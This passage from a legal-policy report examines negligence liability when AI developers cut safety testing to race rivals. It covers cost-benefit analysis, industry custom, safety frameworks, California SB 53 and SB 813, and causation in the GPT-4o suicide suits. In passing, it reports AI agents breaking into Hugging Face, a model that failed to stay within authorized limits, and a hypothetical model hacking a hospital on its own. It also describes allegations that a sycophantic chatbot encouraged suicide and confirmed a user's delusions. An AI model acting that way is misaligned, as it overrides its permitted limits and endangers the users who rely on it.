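The assumption most likely to be wrong in practice is that the rival gains everything the developer loses. Some customers may buy from neither company. If the rival gains only $45 million, the other $15 million is a real loss to society and B rises to $35 million, still below $40 million. If the rival gains less than $40 million, releasing now becomes reasonable.

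The rival's model may also be more dangerous. Judge Richard Posner noted in a 1999 case, which Perry quotes, that a precaution against one type of accident can make another type more likely, and that this should count as a cost of the precaution. If moving customers to the rival would cause more than $20 million of extra expected harm, the delay would do more harm than good. A developer would need evidence about its rival's safety to prove this, and it will often have little. It also should not be able to assume that the rival will be careless, since the rival owes the same duty of care.

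Another reason not to count lost market share applies particularly to races. If the law counted it, each developer could defend an early release by pointing to the other's, and the collective action problem that leads both to cut their tests would also excuse them both. The law would also require less testing the more valuable it was to be first, which is backwards if that value is what makes companies cut their tests.

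The developer might reply that it would have spent some of the profit on making later models safer. That spending would benefit the public, but by much less than $60 million. If the developer spends 10% of its additional profit on safety and the rival spends 5%, the delay takes $3 million away from safety work. That money would have to avert about $20 million of harm, or nearly $7 for each dollar, to justify releasing now. Safety research could conceivably be that productive, but a court that accepted this argument would let the company put today's users at risk in exchange for future spending that it could later cancel.

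No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer may count profit lost to a rival as part of the burden of delay. The economic case for excluding that profit is strong, provided the rival gains most of it. The main obstacle is the older language about what the defendant must sacrifice, which judges may not want to abandon.

### What a jury would decide

This analysis is somewhat remote from an actual trial. Hand put no numbers into his formula. Perry lists dozens of decisions that weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions, including one from the California Supreme Court in 1943, but he acknowledges that the formula's absence from jury instructions might limit its practical significance. *Sleight of Hand*, which criticizes Posner's use of the formula, accepts that these factors are sensible to consider but denies that negligence in American law means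 failing Hand's test.

Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction does not mention costs, profits or competitors. Choi suggests that market conditions might influence what counts as reasonable care for an AI developer, so a company could argue that the race was part of its situation.

A developer would be taking a chance if it argued, as an economist might, that lost sales are part of the burden of delay. Jurors who hear that a company skipped $5 million of tests to keep $60 million of sales may well see greed. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had been unable to reduce the risk. A developer that admitted it could have reduced the risk but didn't want to lose customers would hardly seem more sympathetic.

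Jurors may also compare what individuals stand to lose rather than totals. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that courts should do this in cases that affect many people, starting with the person who bears the highest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. It claims support from well-known jury verdicts and from Hand's own reasoning. If 30 million users share the $15 million cost of the delay, each loses 50 cents, while someone else may lose their life. This comparison makes the case for waiting look even stronger. The method is harder to apply to the developer's $60 million, which could be counted as one large loss to the company or many small losses to its shareholders.

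Still, the formula is useful even when it isn't in the jury instructions. A judge can end a case by ruling that no reasonable jury could find a breach, and lawyers negotiating a settlement have to estimate how a jury would see the facts. Both need to consider whether the skipped tests would have taken little time and money and would have been likely to find the danger. A claimant who proves only that the company wanted to beat its rival has shown a motive for skipping the tests, but hasn't shown that they were worth running.

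### Benefits to outsiders

A developer that waits the four weeks still releases a model with a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident, or $20 million in expected harm. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm because the developer has taken reasonable care, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay for it. Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticizes the Hand formula, and its title refers to the problem that people can impose reasonable risks on others without paying for them.

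Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models either. If a chatbot helps a doctor find the right diagnosis, most of the benefit goes to the patient. Strict liability would make the developer pay for every death that a plausible but wrong suggestion caused, but the developer would not earn a matching amount from the lives the model saved. The developer might then stop offering medical help, or train the model to avoid questions about safe doses of common medicines even where answering would do more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer would in principle be liable only if offering the help was unjustified. Ramakrishnan believes liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in a similar way.

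Defenders of strict liability, including Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, answer that governments should subsidize those whose activities benefit outsiders but still make them pay for any harm they cause. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work for AI. A general subsidy might keep a developer in business, but the developer would still want its model to refuse any request that could lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, the government would have to subsidize particular kinds of answers in particular situations, which would take a lot of expertise and is unlikely to happen soon.

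His criticism of subsidies is convincing, but negligence law may not handle benefits to third parties as well as he suggests. Perry finds that courts have mostly ignored the burdens a precaution places on anyone except the defendant. But *The Domain of Torts* claims that courts have long taken public benefits into account. It quotes *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co.* (1997), a California decision under which operating socially useful machinery in a "regular and necessary" way is not in itself a breach.

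The two accounts may be compatible. *Parsons* protects the ordinary use of a beneficial machine, whereas Perry asks whether the user should have taken one more precaution. A dispute over four weeks of testing is closer to Perry's question. Ramakrishnan himself relies largely on judges to protect beneficial activities by dismissing weak claims early or ruling that there was no duty. He concedes that fear of mistaken verdicts and legal costs could otherwise make developers too cautious under negligence as well.

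When courts do count outside benefits, they should count only the value lost during the delay, because waiting four weeks postpones a model's benefits rather than destroying them. A developer may say that its model will produce $1 billion a year in health benefits that no existing model provides. Four weeks of those benefits is worth about $77 million, more than the $40 million of harm that testing would avert. An early release would then be reasonable, and the health benefits would justify it much better than lost market share would.

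That developer might still have a less burdensome precaution available. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that keeps control of its model can require users to prove their professional identity before using certain capabilities. The developer could let hospitals use the model at once and spend the four weeks testing the public version. The claimant would then argue that the company was careless to release the model to everyone, and the health benefits would be a weak defense.

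A developer might also claim that speed serves national security, because the country whose companies build the best models can use them first. If true, this is a public benefit and belongs in the calculation. Ramakrishnan gives the related example of openly releasing a model with strong hacking abilities, which might help defenders find and repair weaknesses more than it helps attackers, although he says this remains an open question.

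But the security benefit counts only if it comes from the early public release. A government can use a new model while the developer is still testing the consumer version, and a public release also gives the model to the country's adversaries. A developer would need evidence that four weeks made a difference to security, and a general statement about international competition would not be enough.

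*Carroll Towing* arose during wartime, and the barge that sank was carrying flour for the United States government. Hand reasoned that the owner should have expected other people to make mistakes in the "haste and bustle" of the harbor in January 1944, and should therefore have kept someone on board. This suggests that a rush can be a reason to take more care. The case does not rule out a national security defense, however, because the Second Circuit did not have to consider a precaution that would have slowed the war effort.

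### When a comparable model is already available

A developer may also argue that its release added little risk because people could already get a similar model elsewhere. This argument is sound in principle because the Hand formula concerns the harm that a precaution would avert. Suppose the $2 billion accident is a cyberattack, and three-quarters of the expected harm would have happened anyway because criminals could have used an existing model. The release then adds $15 million of expected harm instead of $60 million, and testing would avert only $10 million of that $15 million. Testing and delay cost $20 million, so releasing now is reasonable.

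Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which he thinks will often make it easier to justify releasing another model with them. He quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's new model, which had powerful hacking capabilities, was "not a special model" and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones. But a developer deciding whether to release a model cannot rely on models that do not exist yet. Whether a rival would have released an equally capable model anyway is a question about causation.

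The existing model's capabilities are also only part of the comparison. If the existing model refuses requests to write malicious code and the new one complies, the new one adds risk even if the two are equally skilled. The same is true if the new model is much cheaper, reaches many more people, or has downloadable weights when the older one is available only through the company's website.

If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. Courts could reduce this problem by asking for evidence of the risk each release added, but negligence law judges one defendant's conduct at a time and is not well suited to controlling the total risk.

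The argument is also hard to reconcile with a claim of lost profits. A developer that stands to lose $60 million by waiting presumably offers something customers cannot get elsewhere. Its model could be better at useful tasks and no better at dangerous ones, but the developer would need test results to prove that, and it may not have them if it cut its tests.

The availability of other models is probably a weak defense in the GPT-4o suits. A criminal looking for help can try several models until one cooperates, but someone who confides in ChatGPT every night is not comparing chatbots, and having another one available does not make ChatGPT any safer for him. OpenAI would have to show that he would otherwise have confided in the other chatbot and that it would have answered just as badly.

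## Industry practice, company policies and statutes as measures of care

A jury deciding whether a week of testing was enough will seldom have reliable figures for the risk or for the cost of waiting. The lawyers will therefore compare the developer's conduct with some other standard, such as what other developers do before a release, what the company had promised, or what a statute requires.

### What other developers do

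A court can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (2d Cir. 1932), Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for the loss of two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Other tugs had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter, but the two tugs towing the barges had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, but Hand reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with a barge and its cargo. He wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

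*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper* for the rule that American courts often rely on custom but do not let it override reasonable practice. The case is slightly weaker authority than its fame suggests, because Judge Hand also found that tug owners had no settled custom about radios. Later courts have still followed the broader rule.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Industry custom therefore counts more against a developer that tested less than its competitors than it counts in favor of one that tested as much.

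This asymmetry is appropriate in a release race. When each developer shortens its tests because it expects the others to, the usual practice reflects how much testing a company can do without losing its lead, which may be less than any of them thinks is enough. A coal merchant could have hired a tug with a radio, but a bystander has no similar way to influence how carefully AI developers test. A developer that tests even less than its competitors will have trouble justifying that decision.

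There are so few frontier developers that one company's habits make up much of the industry's custom. The company's own practice before the race intensified may be a better comparison. If the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o prove that it tested GPT-4 for months and GPT-4o for a week, they hardly need evidence of what Google did. OpenAI could answer that its testing methods had become faster, or that GPT-4o resembled a model it had already tested.

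In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil is more pessimistic about what courts do in practice. He claims developers are liable only when they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. He thinks a court would be unlikely to hold OpenAI liable if it did all the standard red teaming and evaluations before releasing a model, and someone then got around the safeguards and ran a huge internet scam. He expects the same result even if the engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

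*The T.J. Hooper* only partly contradicts this. A "well-established" precaution could be one that most of the industry takes, or one that is available and known to work. Hand rejected the first requirement, but the radio met the second because it was on sale and received storm warnings. A claimant who complains about skipped tests can usually meet the second requirement too, since developers know how to run another four weeks of red teaming.

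Weil's criticism is stronger when a developer has run every known test. He quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as still "the subject of original scientific research". He concludes that following them may not protect the public, and that the responsible choice may be to delay the model's release until the practices improve.

Published standards could give courts a firmer measure of care than custom. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already has potential legal weight through negligence law. But the framework describes how an organization should identify and manage risks in general, so a jury could not learn from it how long OpenAI should have tested GPT-4o.

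### A company's own safety framework

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply before release. California courts let juries see a defendant's internal safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's Supreme Court reasoned that such rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible.

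A company's own safety policies are evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they do not define it. A company that promised more than reasonable care requires is not negligent merely because it broke the promise. If it were, lawyers would advise companies not to make any promises.

A framework can still be strong evidence about a race because the company usually writes it before it knows a rival's launch date. Suppose a framework calls for four weeks of testing, and the company stops after one week, when it learns that a competitor is about to release. The jury can infer that the company stopped because of the competitor, and that it had thought the other three weeks of testing were worth the delay.

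Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good records of governance can reduce liability. This is plausible for a developer that follows its own documents, but if it ignores them, they may become the claimant's strongest evidence. They also describe how Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite formal compliance, which gives juries good reason to examine a developer's conduct as well as its records.

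California law now makes some of these promises mandatory. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the legislature's findings, which describe such frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. A claimant can quote that finding against a developer that had no such framework.

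### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has a clause for the case where a rival develops or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards if it:

- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
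- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI adopted this version eleven months after it launched GPT-4o, so the clause could not have justified that launch. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was revising its rules, so more changes may follow. A court would look mainly at the version in force when the model was released.

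Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Such clauses probably help a developer defend against a claim that it broke its own rules. OpenAI's conditions also resemble the defense that a comparable model was already available. A company that follows those conditions will have recorded its reasons before anyone was hurt, and that record is more persuasive than an explanation prepared for trial.

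A company cannot reduce the care it owes to strangers by publishing a policy. Being more protective than a careless rival is a low standard. If one developer releases a model with almost no safeguards, two competitors may each drop to just above its level, and each can then cite the other as evidence of industry custom. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to reject that custom as the measure of reasonable care.

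The OpenAI clause is also of little use to a developer trying to release first, because the developer must confirm that its rival lacks comparable safeguards, which is hard to do before the rival's model is out. In the situation the GPT-4o families describe, with a launch set for the day before Google's, OpenAI would have had to guess whether Google's model had comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is not negligence, but claimants can use the old pledge to show that Anthropic once considered a pause feasible. They can also cite the new condition to argue that the state of the competition, not the risk, now determines whether it stops. Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone, the public would still face its rivals' models. That may be true of a particular model, but Anthropic would have to prove it. If courts don't count profit lost to rivals as part of the burden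 of delay, a company's lead should not affect how much care it owes.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work for safety reasons in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of its latest models' training for two weeks. According to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

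These decisions make it hard to claim that competition rules out any delay. The two-week pause in August was twice as long as the families say OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o. The decisions are weaker evidence that a delay in May 2024 would have been worth its cost. A company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models, so only the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra closely resembles a postponed launch. OpenAI was also responding to an actual break-in. The two companies paused at around the same time, which presumably made stopping less costly for each.

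The claimants may not be able to present these pauses to a jury. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars them from using precautions a defendant took after an accident to prove its earlier negligence. Otherwise, companies might hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the repair would be treated as an admission of fault.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence similarly lets claimants use a later precaution to prove that the precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that. A careful lawyer for OpenAI would concede that the company could have waited and argue that it did not need to.

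California's rule against using later precautions as evidence of fault does not apply to strict liability claims, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The federal rule does apply to claims about defective products. The families in San Francisco therefore have another reason to want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product, because they could then use the safeguards OpenAI added later as evidence that the earlier version was defective. A training pause after a hacking incident would be less useful to them, because it is not obviously a precaution against suicide.

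The rule would not exclude evidence of the 2026 pauses in a suit by someone whom a model injures in 2027, because the pauses came before the injury. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, before Sam Nelson and Alice Carrier died, so their parents can argue that the withdrawal shows what OpenAI already knew.

### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist has broken a statute meant to prevent such collisions, so the cyclist does not have to argue about what a careful driver would have done. Lawyers call this negligence per se.

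Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a defendant is presumed negligent if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belongs to the group the statute protects. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. New York courts usually treat the violation of a state safety statute as negligence in itself, while Illinois courts treat it only as evidence of negligence.

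California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. It requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

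| | Takes effect | Maximum penalty | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | yearly from January 2028 |

These penalties are small next to the value of winning a release race. New York's were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the state attorneys general can collect them. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* report that the New York and Illinois laws give injured people no right to sue under them. Injured people can still sue for negligence,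 and may ask the court to use the statute as a measure of care.

SB 53 will do little to help the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o. It took effect after OpenAI launched the model, and the legislature aimed it at catastrophic risks rather than conversations that contribute to one suicide. The law concerns single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

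A smaller cyberattack would be a closer case. Suppose a developer's framework promises two weeks of hacking tests, but the developer stops after three days to beat a rival. The model then breaks into a hospital network on its own and does $200 million of damage. The developer has violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The hospital would argue that the legislature wanted to prevent such attacks, and that tests capable of catching a billion-dollar attack would have caught this one.

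The developer would reply that the legislature deliberately excluded losses below $1 billion, and that a rule a company writes for itself should not have the force of a statute. The hospital's argument about the kind of harm seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question. Even without the presumption, the hospital could use the broken promise as ordinary evidence of negligence.

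Such rulings could encourage vague frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to testing and safeguards but largely lets the company decide how demanding that approach is. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise of two weeks of testing.

SB 53 limits this a little by requiring other records. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. A developer that weakens its framework to keep up with a rival must therefore explain the change while the race is still going on, and a claimant can compare that explanation with the developer's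 internal messages.

The definition of catastrophic risk also bears on the defense that similar help was already available. It excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore rely on a public textbook but not on a rival's chatbot. This limit applies only to the statutory definition, but a claimant could cite it as a sign that the legislature did not want developers to excuse themselves by pointing to each other's models.

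### When compliance protects

A developer that has obeyed every statute can still be negligent, just as a driver within the speed limit may be going too fast for an icy road. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

The duties in California's SB 53 add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The Legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A developer therefore cannot answer a negligence claim merely by pointing to its published framework. California's AB 316, which bars the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, likewise leaves the general standard of care in place.

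The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could change this position. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, by contrast, a breach of mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

### Audits under SB 813

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, comes closer to giving developers some protection. It creates a voluntary system in which California designates qualified auditors as independent verification organizations. Under an earlier version, summarized in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certifying a model could have given its developer a legal presumption in civil suits. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) described that version as a shield against liability.

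The final text does not include the shield. As reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it makes an audit that follows an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. No one is liable solely for failing to meet such a standard, and no developer has to undergo an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the meaning of the clause unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

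An audit could also work against a developer that released a model without fixing a problem its auditor had found. Under a companion law, AB 1405, an audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and how it should correct any deficiencies, and the auditor must keep the report for at least ten years.

Even a favorable audit may be weak evidence of care in a particular launch. These audits examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. If auditors approve the procedures in January and executives override them in May to release before a rival, the January report shows that the company had good procedures, but not that it followed them. The conversations in the GPT-4o suits may also fall outside the audits' scope.

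No company can obtain an audit from a designated organization yet. SB 813 gave the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria, and an executive order of 18 September moved that deadline up to May 2027. The order also requested advice on placing auditors inside frontier developers' offices. An auditor who was there when executives shortened a test would be a far more useful witness than one who had visited four months earlier.

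### Trading certified care for protection from suits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a stronger incentive than SB 813 provides. The government would authorize private bodies to check whether developers met a heightened standard of care. A developer that opted in and met the standard would receive protection from tort suits over users' misuse of its models. These bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards.

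Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company because developers change their models almost weekly. The bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill.

Fathom argues for expert standards because a jury may otherwise have to decide, ten years later, which tests a company should have run in a field that was still new. By then the technology will have changed so much that the verdict will be little guide to developers. With a certified standard, developers would know in advance what they had to do.

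The protection that comes with a certificate could slow a release race. In the example at the start of this report, cutting tests gave each developer a net gain of 20. If a developer lost its certificate for cutting tests, and the protection was worth more than 20, the developer would do better to keep testing. It would also know that its rival faced the same choice.

But the protection is valuable only if developers otherwise expect to lose a fair number of suits, or to spend heavily on winning them. A developer that meets a heightened standard already has a good defense to a negligence claim. The certificate would spare it the cost of a trial and the risk of a mistaken verdict. It would also protect a developer whose carelessness the certifier had missed, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

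Competing certifiers create another problem, because a developer in a hurry has reason to choose the least demanding one. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. AI Frontiers warns more generally of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may protect companies that comply with regulation, but urge caution because industry may find it easier to influence a single regulator than many courts in different states.

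Weil's doubts about best practices also apply to certification. If the best available safeguards are inadequate, a certificate shows only that the developer used them. A developer protected by a certificate would have less reason to invent better safeguards or to delay release until someone else did.

Much would also depend on how the statute defines misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious code is plainly misusing it, but someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may be using it in the way its design encourages. In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI attributed Adam's death partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. If the statute adopted that view, a certificate could end a case like his before a jury heard how long the company had tested the model.

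## Causation: skipped tests, replaceable releases and several racers

A family could prove that OpenAI carelessly cut its tests short and still lose, because a negligent defendant is liable only for the harm its negligence caused. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which the claimant must show that a specific injury would not have happened without specific wrongful conduct (Robertson 2009). The claimant must prove this is more likely than not, which lawyers often describe as a chance above 50 percent. California jurors decide instead whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, but conduct does not ordinarily count as one if the same harm would have happened without it.

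The wrongful conduct is the haste, not the release itself. If a driver reading messages hits a cyclist who swerved too suddenly for anyone to stop, her reading did not cause his injury, because an attentive driver would have hit him too. Similarly, a family that proves ChatGPT contributed to a death must still connect the death to the missing tests. Ramakrishnan notes that scholars sometimes call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation".

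### What the missing tests would have changed

The claimant has to show that the omitted test would have found the fault, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that the injury would then not have happened. Small doubts about each step add up. If each step is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, all three together are 51% likely and the claimant barely wins. At 75% each, the figure is only 42%, and the claimant loses even though the evidence for each step was fairly good. Jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, but a defense lawyer can still explain to them how the doubts add up.

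OpenAI's best argument may be that more testing would have found nothing. It says GPT-4o passed its mental health tests before launch. If the weeks of testing that OpenAI allegedly cut would have added only more tests of the same kind, the model would probably have passed those too.

When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, it admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time", IBTimes UK reports. This may help the families, because it suggests that a test following simulated users through weeks of conversation might have caught what shorter tests missed. But the statement concerns a later update. The families would still have to show that a careful developer would have run such a test, or that OpenAI had planned one for May 2024, so the original test plan may be the most important document in these cases.

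The families could also ask for the missing tests to be run now. If OpenAI has kept the launch version of GPT-4o, experts for both sides could test it, whereas nobody can inspect a barge that sank years ago. They would need to test the right version, because OpenAI kept changing the model. Sam Nelson and Alice Carrier both died after the April 2025 withdrawal. If the dangerous behavior came from a later update, better tests in May 2024 would not have found it, and their parents would need to show that OpenAI tested the update carelessly.

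The evidence on whether OpenAI would have acted on a bad test result is mixed. The families say Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for testing, and an executive who did that might also have ignored the results. A review by a Georgetown Law institute, cited by IBTimes UK, noted that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment safety team and lost senior safety researchers in the year before the sycophantic update, so there may have been few people left to insist on a fix. But OpenAI did withdraw that update once the problem became obvious.

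A developer should not be able to escape liability by arguing that it would have ignored the test results. In the English case *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor who had failed to attend a sick child said that she would not have given him the necessary treatment even if she had come. The House of Lords reasoned that this would be no defense if withholding the treatment would itself have been negligent, but found that it would not have been negligent in that case. An American court could sensibly apply the same reasoning to a developer and ask whether a reasonable company would have released the model after seeing the results.

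Finally, the plaintiff must show that testing would have prevented the injury by leading to a safer model, a better safeguard or no release. A delay alone would not be enough. If OpenAI had launched an identical model in June 2024 instead of May, someone who died in the summer of 2025 would probably have died anyway.

Chat logs are the obvious evidence, particularly for Nelson's parents, who say ChatGPT refused to advise him about drugs until GPT-4o arrived. Experts could also replay a user's messages many times through the launch version and a repaired one. If the launch version gave a dangerous answer in 40 of 100 runs and the repaired one in 4, the repair would probably have prevented such an answer. The comparison gets less reliable as a conversation goes on, since the user would have responded differently to different answers. It also cannot show what the user would have done after the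 conversation.

OpenAI will point to other causes. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI alleges in its answer to the Raine complaint that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. Carrier's complaint states that Alice had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder and argues that this made her particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's design. An earlier illness does not defeat a claim, because an injury can have several but-for causes. But each family must persuade the jury that the death would probably not have happened if OpenAI had been careful, and evidence of an earlier illness may make that harder.

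### When courts accept weaker proof

Weil thinks many claims will fail because claimants must connect the injury to the missing tests. Nobody can trace an answer through the inner workings of a model, so he would make developers strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would have left a category of deserving claimants without a remedy. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, even though this is hard to prove.

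Some of his other examples go further. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (4th Cir. 1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (2d Cir. 1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

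Calabresi's rule would help a family only if the skipped tests were for the kind of danger that caused the harm. If OpenAI had skipped a week of tests for knowledge about biological weapons, that would not have made a suicide more likely.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be even more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved them, and could also have testified about what happened. Similarly, a safety test protects users and leaves a record of how the model behaved.

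The same court later refused to extend *Haft* to drug companies whose product had harmed people decades earlier, because the passage of time, rather than the companies' negligence, had made the evidence unavailable (*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Mosk 1980). A family that lacks evidence because the developer never ran a test is closer to the *Haft* family. But if experts can still run the test on a stored copy of the model, the missing record is a weaker reason to shift the burden of proof.

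There is also a policy argument for relaxing the proof of causation. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that tests its product may create evidence that the product causes harm, and a strict requirement rewards companies for not finding out whether their products are harmful. A developer in a release race already has a commercial reason to stop testing early, and it would be unfortunate if doing so also protected it in court.

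These rules mostly help a claimant reach a jury, which may still find that the tests would not have prevented the harm. They also depend on strong proof of carelessness. According to a comment in the *Restatement (Third)* that Ramakrishnan quotes, many courts are lenient about causation when the wrongdoing is clear and the claimant has gathered all the evidence she reasonably can. If the GPT-4o families prove that Altman cut the tests to beat Google, a judge may be more willing to let them argue causation on thin evidence.

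### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Proving carelessness is also expensive, and Ramakrishnan worries that claimants will struggle to find expert witnesses, because many specialists have worked for frontier developers or may still own shares in them. Independent testing organizations have a reason not to testify against developers, because they depend on them for access to their models.

He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine for negligence. If a model behaved in an egregiously flawed way, that behavior would be enough evidence of breach for the case to reach a jury. The claimant would not need the developer's internal emails or an expert on testing. A court could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

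The idea comes from existing law. In product liability, many states treat an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect. In negligence, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. Ramakrishnan thinks egregious behavior by a model supports the same inference, because the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

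The developer could still present evidence that it had tested carefully, and the jury could decide in its favor. A judge might go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan describes both approaches.

Some of the suits against OpenAI fit the doctrine well. Ramakrishnan's examples of a malfunction include encouraging a user to commit suicide and confirming a plainly psychotic user's delusions. These resemble the allegations about Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg. Nelson's overdose is harder to classify. If ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice about combining drugs, it violated a clear expectation of safety. But a frank, accurate answer about doses might protect some users, and Ramakrishnan does not want liability to discourage useful medical information.

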